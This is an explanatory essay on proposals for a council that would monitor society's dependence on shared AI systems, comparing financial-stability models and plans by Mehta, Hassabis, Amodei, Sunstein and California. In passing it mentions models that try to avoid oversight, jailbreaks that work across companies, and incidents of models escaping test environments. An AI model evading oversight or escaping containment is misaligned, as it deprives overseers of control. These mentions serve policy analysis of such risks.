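# Proposals for a council to watch society's dependence on AI, and the objections to them

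## What a council on AI dependence would do

"Dependence council" is shorthand for a proposed public body that would monitor how far a society relies on artificial intelligence, especially on the few AI systems that many organisations share. No institution has that name. Supporters want the council to watch the risk that many organisations fail at once because they rely on the same AI, and how much say people keep over important decisions. They usually model it on the financial stability councils that governments created after the 2008 banking crisis to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole.

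As of early December 2026, no government or international organisation appears to have set up a body with this economy-wide mandate. The closest idea is Canada's "global technology stability board", which would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, the international body that watches for risks in finance. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters on 3 December that the need had become more urgent, but did not answer directly when they asked whether the board will exist, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*. In September Solomon described a board that would test AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The same week, twenty countries, including Canada, urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification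 and convene states when AI models pass certain levels of capability, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Both plans concern what a model might do, whereas a dependence council would examine how society is affected when a model that passed all its tests goes offline or makes the same mistake in thousands of offices at once.

### Correlated reliance and human influence

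Correlated reliance means that many organisations depend on the same or similar AI systems, so they fail or make mistakes together. Suppose a job applicant's CV has an unusual layout. If ten employers each sift applications in their own way, one or two may misread it. If all ten use screening software built on the same model, and that model cannot read the layout, she receives ten rejections and cannot find out why.

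Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this situation, in which one model underlies hundreds of products, a "monoculture". They add that different models can also fail together if their developers trained them on similar data or designed them similarly. Counting suppliers would therefore understate the problem. Counting the purposes AI is used for would also understate it, since European Central Bank researchers found that AI could expose financial firms to shared risks even where the firms used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

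Government action, as well as technical faults, has already cut many users off from the same system at once. On 12 June 2026 the US company Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government order against their use by foreign nationals. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called this "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). The episode is limited evidence, because Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release only the week before, so few organisations can have built much on it. It showed that everyone can lose access overnight, but not how much harm that would do if people had used the system for years.

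The other thing the council would watch is human influence, meaning people's practical ability to decide, contest and reverse what institutions do. A tenant whose housing benefit stopped without explanation could once go to the office and have a caseworker read the file and restart the payment. Suppose an AI system now makes the decision, the clerk at the desk has no authority to change it, and a second AI system reads the appeal. The tenant now has much less influence, even though their legal rights are the same.

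Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how this could happen to a whole society. They distinguish people's explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence they have because economies and states have always needed human labour and thought. The caseworker who balked at an absurd rule was a check that nobody had designed, and it is lost when the caseworker is replaced. In their view, implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it. They fear that a decline in human influence could reinforce itself, with companies using wealth from AI to shape politics and culture in favour of more AI, until the loss became effectively irreversible. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure a decline.

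Correlated reliance can occur without loss of influence, and vice versa. Every court in a country could use the same model to transcribe hearings while judges still decided the cases. Reliance would then be heavily correlated, but the judges would keep their influence. A hundred public agencies might instead buy from a hundred unrelated suppliers, and people would still lose influence if no agency kept staff who could overturn a decision. A council that looked only at AI companies' market shares would miss this second problem.

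### Use and dependence

Dependence is how much an organisation or a society would lose, and for how long, if it had to do without an AI system. It is easy to confuse with use, which is how much work the AI does.

Two hypothetical firms show the difference between using AI and depending on it. Firm A uses AI in 90% of its tasks, but its staff did all of them by hand until recently and could go back to doing so within a day. Firm B uses AI in 20% of its tasks and no longer employs anyone who can do them. If AI became unavailable, Firm A would lose 90% of one day's work, or 0.9 days. If Firm B needed 120 working days to hire and train replacements, and the affected tasks stopped in the meantime, it would lose 20% of 120 days, or 24 days, which is about 27 times as much. Firm B's loss could be larger, because this estimate assumes that its other work can continue, which it probably couldn't if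 the affected tasks include payroll or invoicing. A survey that asked both firms how much AI they use would wrongly rank Firm A as more dependent.

The distinction also applies to AI products. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) argues that customers can switch fairly easily between AI models, which are becoming interchangeable for most tasks. AI agents act for their users, for instance by sending emails or buying things, and he says they are much harder to leave once they have learned a person's preferences and have access to their bank, calendar and email. Von Thun directs the European arm of a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, and he gives no figures on how often people switch. If he is right, two products with the same number of users could create very different levels of dependence.

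After the June shutdown, the British cabinet told the business department to estimate the economic damage if the country lost access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a Financial Times report. That was a hurried, one-off estimate that covered only new models. A dependence council would repeat the estimate every year and include the older systems that organisations have had time to build their work around.

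### The macroprudential idea

The case for a separate body rests on an idea from bank supervision. Ten banks might each hold a tenth of their assets in the same type of mortgage bond. An examiner looking at any one of them would find that it could sell its bonds in a bad week and absorb a modest loss, but that finding assumes the other nine aren't selling. If all ten sell, buyers are scarce, the price falls much further, and every bank takes a loss that no examiner planned for. Macroprudential policy addresses this kind of risk by focusing on the stability of the whole system rather than the soundness of each firm.

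Hospitals could face the same problem as banks. Each hospital may have a sensible plan to switch to the next-largest AI supplier if its own fails. But if every hospital has the same plan, that supplier will receive them all at once and be unable to serve them. An audit of a single hospital would not reveal this. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reported in *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* that Carney, who ran two central banks before he entered politics, compared the AI sector's interlocking dependencies with those of 2008 and asked for "redundancy and diversity".

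Proposals for such a council usually model it on three financial bodies. According to the NZ Herald, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a council of financial regulators, including the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, that was created after the 2008 crisis and deals with systemic risks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) says it coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the European Union's financial system as a whole. The FSB has already applied this approach to AI in finance. It warned that heavy use of the same models and specialised hardware could lead financial institutions to behave like a herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Financial Watchdogs to Ramp Up Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

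### Five design choices

Anyone who drafted a law for a dependence council would have to settle its mandate, its membership, its data, its powers and its accountability.

The council's mandate would set out which risks it must look for. In finance, the regulation that established the ESRB defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. Hacker and colleagues relay a legal scholar's worry that Europe's newer digital laws use the same term without the explicit mandates and sets of indicators that finance has. Writing such a mandate is hard even in finance. The economist Jon Danielsson points out in *AI and Systemic Risk* (2024) that nobody can state the most important macroprudential goals except very abstractly. A goal such as "people can still reverse important decisions" is even more abstract.

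The breadth of what a council watches also matters. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) uses terms borrowed from finance to describe an early-warning system that covers only the AI developers run inside their own companies. The ESRB's scientific advisers came closer to the wider concern when they wrote that complete human reliance on AI could bring "extreme societal dependency" (ESRB, 2025). World Commerce Review's summary of their work, *AI and systemic risk*, calls that possibility hypothetical for now. A financial board can do little about it in any case, since most of society lies outside its remit.

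A council on AI dependence would be harder to fill than FSOC, which could seat the heads of existing regulators, because much office work, where AI spreads fastest, has no regulator. As an alternative, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test advanced models, funded by the AI companies and with a majority of independent experts on its board (TechCentral, *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, asked for a third party that no single industry player dominates (Platt and Dobby, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails*). Both were thinking about the safety of models, but the people who know about dependence are mostly the buyers, such as hospital managers and school heads, and the staff who used to do the work.

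The same applies to data. An AI company can count its customers and their requests, but it cannot tell whether a customer still employs anyone who could do the job unaided. A council would have to get that information from the organisations themselves, through surveys, compulsory reports or drills in which they switch the system off for a day. Drills would probably give the most accurate answer, but they would also be the most expensive, and some organisations, such as hospitals, could run them only with great care.

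A council's powers could range from publishing reports to issuing orders. In November, a report by California's government proposed letting state officials halt an AI model immediately on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to approve the proposal. This power might do harm in the hands of a dependence council, since a sudden halt is what the council would exist to prepare for. The milder power to require fallback mechanisms would fit better. Project SAIL, a British industry taskforce, wants the government to require them in public services that rely on advanced models hosted by a supplier, beginning with healthcare, according to ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*.

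Accountability determines who can correct the council when it is wrong. Informal negotiation ended Washington's June restrictions on AI models within weeks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who regard such presidential action as less transparent, accountable and stable than statute. A council founded by law could be required to report to a parliament, give reasons for its findings and answer to the courts. The Californian plan provides some of this accountability, since developers could challenge an order and the state would have to investigate after each one.

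### Monitor, coordinator or regulator

Depending on these choices, the council could be a monitor, a coordinator or a regulator. Suppose it learns that seven in ten hospitals in a country run their patient records through one AI model. A monitor would publish the figure, explain the danger and leave the response to others. A coordinator would ask the health ministry, the hospitals and the supplier to agree on a shared fallback, though any of them could refuse. A regulator would order the hospitals to maintain an alternative and penalise those that did not.

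British finance already has something like a monitor in the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a forum for regulators and firms. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion in June of how reliance on shared technical systems could create common points of failure. Britain's Council for Science and Technology has asked for a coordinator, a single government lead on the country's capacity to build and control its own AI, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal regulator with legal power to block unsafe models. Real bodies mix these roles. FSOC, for example, monitors and coordinates, but it can also put a firm under stricter duties by designating it, which means officially finding that the firm matters to the whole system.

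How much the choice matters depends on whether monitoring is enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study, concludes that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that only limits on shared dependence, set in advance, can reduce it. If that holds outside finance, a council limited to monitoring would be useful only to the extent that others acted on its findings.

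### Five objections

Even a well-designed council faces five objections. The first is surveillance. To learn who depends on AI, the council would need detailed records of how firms and people use it, and those records could be used to watch them. The second is indicator gaming, in which organisations improve whatever number the council measures without reducing the risk behind it. The third is false reassurance, in which a clean report leads everyone to relax while the danger grows. The fourth is that the council might see a problem coming but lack the legal or practical power to change what firms or agencies do. The fifth is capture, in which the council comes to serve the AI industry it oversees or the government that appoints its members.

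## What has been proposed so far

Most people who have published plans for a new body to oversee AI wanted to stop companies from releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could escape its owner's control. They were not addressing society's dependence on AI, but two of the plans borrow from financial stability policy, as supporters of a dependence council do.

### The Geotechnology Stability Board

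The older of the two proposals came from Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the AI company Inflection. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), they argued that AI needed something like macroprudential policy, which they called "technoprudentialism". They wanted a scientific panel like the UN's climate panel to establish the facts, and an arrangement like arms control to restrain the race between the United States and China. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond when AI caused dangerous disruption.

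Like the FSB, the board would look for weaknesses in the system as a whole and bring national authorities together to deal with them. It would also talk directly to the largest technology companies, because Bremmer and Suleyman think these companies matter to political stability as the biggest banks matter to finance. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. That power would be hard to use because, as TechCentral noted when discussing a later plan, no authority can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public.

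Bremmer and Suleyman did not list the board's members, but they wanted a body "similarly technocratic" to the FSB, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and regulators. They also thought that companies, scientists, trade unions and civil society groups should take part in AI governance more broadly, with states keeping a final veto.

They wrote that most countries will get advanced AI only through their relations with a handful of rich companies and states, but they did not ask the board to track this dependence. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page summary of the plan, gives the risk that rogue groups could turn AI into a weapon as the reason for the board. The board's mandate, read generously, would cover a country whose hospitals all use one model, but the plan does not require the board to look for such cases. As of December 2026, the board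 has not been set up. The most similar proposal is Canada's global technology stability board.

### Mehta's early-warning system

Pranav Mehta of MATS Research, an AI safety research programme, wrote the more detailed plan, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. He based it on Basel III, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Some of those rules respond to conditions across the whole banking system, for instance by requiring banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta proposed an equivalent for AI companies. It would first cover the models they use internally, because these are often the most capable versions and are the least regulated. Public products would be covered in a second phase.

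The system has two layers. Layer A handles warnings. A "finder" who notices a problem, such as a model that tries to avoid oversight, would send a structured report to a government coordinator. The finder may work for the company, for a government evaluator or independently. The coordinator would rank the report by severity, check whether similar problems have appeared elsewhere, and pass the report to one of four working groups, which deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. These groups, made up of government evaluators, outside experts and company staff on rotation, would follow response plans agreed in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network, and could take extreme cases to the US National Security Council.

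The check across companies is the macroprudential part. If the same jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safety rules) works on two companies' models within a few weeks, each company sees a flaw in its own product, but only the coordinator can see that both products have it.

Layer B decides how strict the precautions should be. Each model gets three scores, and the main one, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much harm the model could do if it misbehaved:

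ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most independent system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, and reflects the share of other systems and users the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model.

Mehta works through the case of Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 of a company's own researchers use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot put code into service by itself. Its reach is only 0.15, though it would be lower still if the model did not write to a software pipeline that other systems use. The score is therefore:

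3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

Mehta places Model X in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵, even though the model would seem to fall below that threshold. He sets the precautions by the cautious end of each estimate, so that a company gains nothing by revealing little. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25, which gives a score of about 6.4 × 10²⁵. He attributes the placement to the company's partial disclosure of the model's tools, but on his own figures, doubt about reach matters more. If the company disclosed everything about the tools and autonomy settled at 0.70, the cautious score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

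The other two scores concern testing. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find faults, with less credit for testers who are not independent or who had limited access. Model X has 1,680 hours on record, but the company's own staff did 1,200 of them, and those count for 0.3 each. The weighted total is 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. Its owner would have to restrict its network access, stop it writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, add no new users or tools, and submit to an outside evaluation. Mehta calls all these thresholds illustrative and accepts that companies would have an incentive to game the scores.

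He also proposes a tier of "systemically important AI institutions", modeled on the rules for the world's most important banks. A company would enter the tier if its failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the AI sector, because of what its models can do, how much computing power it controls or how many other systems rely on it. The stricter duties would depend on the company's overall size and reach as well as the score of any one model.

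The formula would miss dependence, although reach and systemic importance sound close to it. For example, an old model might transcribe doctors' notes in every hospital in a country. If its training took 10²⁵ operations, its autonomy is 0.1 and its reach is the maximum, 1, its score is 10²⁴, about a thirtieth of Model X's. Yet if both models went offline, the hospitals would probably lose far more than the 400 researchers would. Mehta built the score to estimate harm from a model that misbehaves. A council that wanted to estimate the harm from a model's absence would need a different formula, with a term for how long users would take to manage without it.

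A better starting point for such a council is Mehta's brief suggestion that AI companies write plans for retiring or shutting down their models. Large banks write similar plans, called "living wills", for closing down in an orderly way. Mehta expects the AI companies' plans to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. If the plans had to name the organisations that use a model and explain what each would do without it, they would contain much of what the council needs to know.

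Mehta's proposed voluntary pilot has no official host as of December 2026. He suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports, and that the government's AI testing centre could do the technical work. He acknowledges that neither can compel companies to report. The testing centre is also weak. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

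### Bodies to test or license models

In the summer of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies published plans for regulating the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three of the plans and found that all three targeted a small class of very powerful new models. The plans differed mainly in whether the government should make the final decision. Their focus on new models limits their use for a dependence council, because organisations tend to build their work around models that have been available for some time.

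In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be similar to FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would set benchmarks for deciding which models count as "frontier". Companies would at first submit those models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its owner could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Its reliance on industry money would leave it open to capture by the industry.

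Hassabis acknowledged that harder economic and philosophical questions would remain even if the technical work succeeded and that technologists alone should not settle them, but he did not say which institution should. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue that leaving out such questions would threaten the regulator itself, because the public would not trust one that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. If they are right, a testing body would have reason to examine dependence in order to keep the public's trust, whether or not its staff thought the risk was large.

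Washington ordered the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. Hassabis's proposed body could have examined Fable 5 before release and handled later flaws through an agreed procedure. But as TechCentral pointed out, Washington would still have had the power to order the shutdown. Countries that use advanced AI without building it would have no seat on the body's board and would be as dependent as before, though shutdowns might become more predictable.

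The plan made quick progress at first. Within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee it. Hassabis hoped to have the regulator running before the end of the year. In December, however, the White House was setting deadlines for a voluntary accord with six companies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord relies on separate checks at each company, which could not reveal a weakness that the companies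 share.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposed giving the government more power from the start. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every AI model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this proposal with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block anything.

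Amodei insisted that the blocking power should cover only the four risks, to protect companies from political favouritism. That is a sensible safeguard, but it would also prevent his agency from acting on dependence even if its staff saw a problem coming. Elsewhere in the essay he proposed two related measures that would not fall to the new agency. He wanted governments to collect much better statistics on AI and jobs. He also wanted accountability rules for autonomous weapons, warning that an army of autonomous drones might carry out unlawful orders that trained people would probably refuse. People's ability to refuse is the kind of human check that Kulveit and colleagues call implicit influence.

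Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. In late November, the lawyer Tam wrote in *United States* that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require independent audits, testing before release or ways to shut models down. None had become law.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal leaves the most room for risks other than dependence on AI. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) offers sixteen tentative notes on a new federal agency, preferably with five members and a chair. The agency could make rules, require regular reports from AI companies, impose fines and issue emergency orders, in most cases subject to court review. Sunstein was unsure whether it should also license companies or take its funding from them. He would have liked to protect the members from political pressure, but thought recent Supreme Court decisions probably prevent Congress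 from making the agency independent. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

Sunstein suggested that the commission report on AI's risks within 90 days of its creation. He did not specify which risks, so the first report could cover both dependence and human influence. The commission would struggle to say much about them, though, because he proposed a reporting duty for AI companies but not for their customers. His notes are an outline for legislators, and by December they had not led to a commission.

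### International calls and California's plan

Finland, Norway and more than twenty other countries have called for an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. Their plan includes common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations, according to an essay in IPS Journal by Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This appears to be the same call that Canada joined in September, and it remains a request to other governments. Ramos complains that the UN Security Council did not consider the call at its meeting on AI.

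In October, four hundred scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a body with a narrower job. It would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious safety incidents, Infostart reported. The signatories thought the companies' voluntary promises were not enough, and they wanted the most advanced models kept off outside networks at first, under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes, not to a threat to humanity's survival. The letter has not yet led to a new body.

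An incident register would be somewhat useful to a dependence council because it would show which failures had happened at more than one company. But it would contain nothing about a model that worked perfectly until it became unavailable.

California's proposals go further than any of these. Its government released recommendations on 18 November that would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, release and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Licensed auditors would do the testing, and state officials might choose each company's auditor, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents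 within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

The plan's best-known feature is the emergency power to halt a model. UA.News reported that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. To choose between a partial and a complete halt, they would need to know who relies on the model and for what. Any state that can switch off an AI system needs this information, even if it never sets up a council to collect it.

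From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills to enact the recommendations, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it would watch | Who would sit on it | What it could do | Dependence and human influence |
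|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board | AI threats to geopolitical stability | Technocrats; members not listed | Coordinate states; take down dangerous models | Authors note countries' dependence on a few suppliers, but give the board no task on it |
| Mehta's early-warning system | Models used inside AI companies | A government coordinator and mixed working groups | Require stricter controls as scores worsen | Reach score and shutdown plans touch on dependence; no measure of human influence |
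| Hassabis's standards body | Dangerous abilities of the newest models | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others | Test models; later, keep those that fail off the US market | Left to society at large |
| Amodei's agency | Four risks from very large models | Government staff or authorised private testers | Block or reverse a release | Outside the agency's powers; separate policies on jobs and autonomous weapons |
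| Sunstein's commission | AI risks in general | Probably five members with a chair | Make rules, demand reports, impose fines, issue emergency orders | Not named, but the mandate has room for both |
| Finnish-Norwegian agency | Models past dangerous levels of capability | Not settled | Set standards; coordinate a response | Not named; Ramos wants it to assess effects on people |
| Scientists' letter | Containment and safety incidents | Not settled | Set standards; keep a public register | Not named |
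| California's recommendations | Models in training, release and use | State officials and licensed auditors | Order a shutdown; limit AI that designs AI | Not a main aim, though the shutdown power creates a need for data on dependence |

None of the eight proposals focuses on dependence, and none would measure people's practical ability to contest or reverse decisions. Some describe part of the problem but propose an institution for a different one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, does the same. It lists dependence on a few model providers among AI's systemic risks, and describes how a failure at all the main ones could bring down banking, healthcare and food distribution together. Its main recommendations are for responding to such a crisis, and include draft treaties that governments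 could adopt quickly and formal crisis powers for national AI safety institutes. It does not propose a body to work out in advance which hospitals or banks would fail.

Who wrote the plans, and when, may partly explain why they focus on what models can do rather than on society's dependence on them. Hassabis, Amodei and Suleyman all build AI, and builders know more about what a model can do than about which skills its customers have lost. California's panel reported after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Slowly growing dependence causes no incident until something fails, so nobody has a reason to convene a panel about it.

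### A new body or a wider mandate

A new institution or existing ones could watch society's dependence on AI. People already debate this choice for AI in general, and Ramos argues for a new body. When the UN Security Council met in September to discuss AI, it heard from the heads of AI companies, and Bengio was the only non-government speaker from outside the industry. The meeting did not cover AI's effects on jobs, inequality and society. Ramos thinks this was almost inevitable because the Security Council's mandate is peace and security. She also thinks AI threatens to replace human judgment, which is close to the loss of influence that a dependence council would track.

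Many members of the Council warned at the same session that its work should not intrude on other UN agencies that deal with AI. New bodies usually face a similar objection, that they duplicate work, ask the same organisations for the same information and blur responsibility. Ramos argues that the overlap is a reason to create a new body, because so many agencies already have a share of the subject that none of them is in charge.

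She cites as precedents the International Energy Agency, which governments created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which they created in 1989 to fight money laundering. In both cases they started with the job to be done and did not wait for a perfect institutional fit. For AI she wants an independent technical staff that assesses each country's performance, like the one behind the OECD's anti-bribery convention. Member states then approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so one country cannot block it.

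Ramos also identifies the main weakness in her case. The Basel Committee, which writes the bank rules that Mehta copied, works because its members are officials with roughly the same job in each country. AI has no equivalent officials. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. A new international body on dependence would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because its members would need to understand hospitals, courts and payroll departments as well as AI.

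Wilkinson and colleagues have better evidence for relying on existing institutions. They studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on institutions, expertise and monitoring already in place. Three cases is a small sample, and the finding also supports building a monitor now, so that it is in place when a crisis comes. Officials with existing powers tend to favour using the institutions they have. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, says the Union's AI Act is suited to handling the risks of uncontrolled AI systems, Infostart reported.

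Some critics of a new agency worry more about who would control it than about duplication. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns against relying on goodwill. According to TechCentral, he has noted that bodies such as the Basel Committee worked because ignoring their rules carried real penalties. By that reasoning, a new body, or an existing one with a wider mandate, would achieve little if it could only make suggestions.

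Whether a new council is needed to watch dependence on AI depends on what existing regulators cannot see. Suppose the regulators of hospitals, power companies and banks each ask their own sector for a fallback plan. Each learns that 600 organisations would switch to the same second AI supplier, which has room for 1,000 new customers. Each regulator would find its own sector's plan sound, but in a real failure 1,800 organisations would try to switch and 800 would find no place. This could happen even if every regulator did its job well, because nobody was responsible for adding up the three numbers.

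A small central office could combine regulators' findings without collecting any information itself, if the law required the regulators to send them. Mehta describes a similar division of labour, in which private regulators would examine the AI companies and a public coordinator would combine their reports. This arrangement answers most of the complaint about duplicating regulators' work. It does not help with ordinary office workplaces, which have no regulator whose mandate a government could widen, or with human influence, which sector regulators do not measure. The case for a new body is strongest in these two areas, because the central office would have to gather its own information.

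## What models of shared reliance and lost influence show

In the example of the three regulators, the danger was that a second supplier had too few places. Shared reliance can also do harm when every supplier stays online, as in the example where ten employers' screening software misread the same CV.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose 20 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each hospital's system has a 5% chance of being wrong about a given type of case, such as a rare fracture. On average, one hospital will be wrong (20 × 0.05 = 1), whether they all share one system or use 20 unrelated ones. But the chance that all 20 are wrong is 5% if they share a system, and effectively zero (0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶) if their systems are unrelated.

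Suppose two hospitals use AI systems that are each wrong 5% of the time, and a patient of one goes to the other for a second opinion. If the systems' errors are unrelated, both hospitals will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If the hospitals share a system, both will be wrong 5% of the time, and the second opinion will be worthless. An inspector who checked only one hospital would find a 5% error rate in either case.

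The variance, which measures how far the number of wrong hospitals tends to stray from its average, captures what the inspector misses:

Variance = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of hospitals, p is the chance that each is wrong, and ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals' mistakes, which the formula takes to be the same for every pair. If the mistakes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance is 0.95. If the hospitals always err together, ρ is 1 and the variance is 19. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the variance, to about 2.8. With 200 hospitals, the same correlation would make the variance about 21 times as large as with none, so a correlation too weak for two hospitals to notice could matter a great deal to a country.

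Hospitals could reach this position by making good decisions. Suppose a new system is wrong only 2% of the time and all 20 hospitals switch to it. The average number of hospitals making a mistake falls from 1 to 0.4, and a regulator who compared error rates would approve every purchase. But if a regional team of specialists can correct mistakes at no more than four hospitals at once, the chance that five or more need the team rises from about 0.26% with the old, unrelated systems to 2% with the shared one.

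The hospitals may still be right to switch. If the harm adds up from one hospital to the next, the shared system is better because it makes fewer mistakes. It is worse only if a joint failure does more damage than the same number of separate failures, for instance because it overwhelms the people who would fix the problem. A council would need to know where joint failures do this extra damage, as well as how many organisations share a system.

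Buyers who choose separately are also likely to end up with the same few suppliers. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that AI companies need scarce computing power, staff and data, and gain an advantage as they grow. This keeps competitors out and favours a few large vendors. The authorities may not see this concentration, because each collects its own data and shares little of it. Danielsson and Uthemann note that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of the financial crisis.

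The correlation is a property of the group, so testing the AI model alone would not reveal it either. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk mainly according to whether their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this could miss a smaller system built deep into critical infrastructure. Mehta's score could miss such a system too.

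### A monoculture index for finance

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to estimate shared reliance in a real industry, investment management. In their model, some investors trade on AI predictions and others on human judgement. The AI predictions share an error. If that error makes the investors who use AI sell, the price falls. The lower price can damage the asset's real value, for instance by making it harder for a company to borrow. AI systems that retrain on the new prices also make more pessimistic predictions, which leads to more selling.

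Meng and Chen suggest that supervisors track this risk with an AI Monoculture Index:

AI Monoculture Index = φ × ρ × β

φ is the share of institutions that use AI. ρ is the weight of the shared error in AI predictions. β is how strongly a wrong price changes the asset's real value. All three run from 0 to 1. Their estimates are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which give an index of about 0.12.

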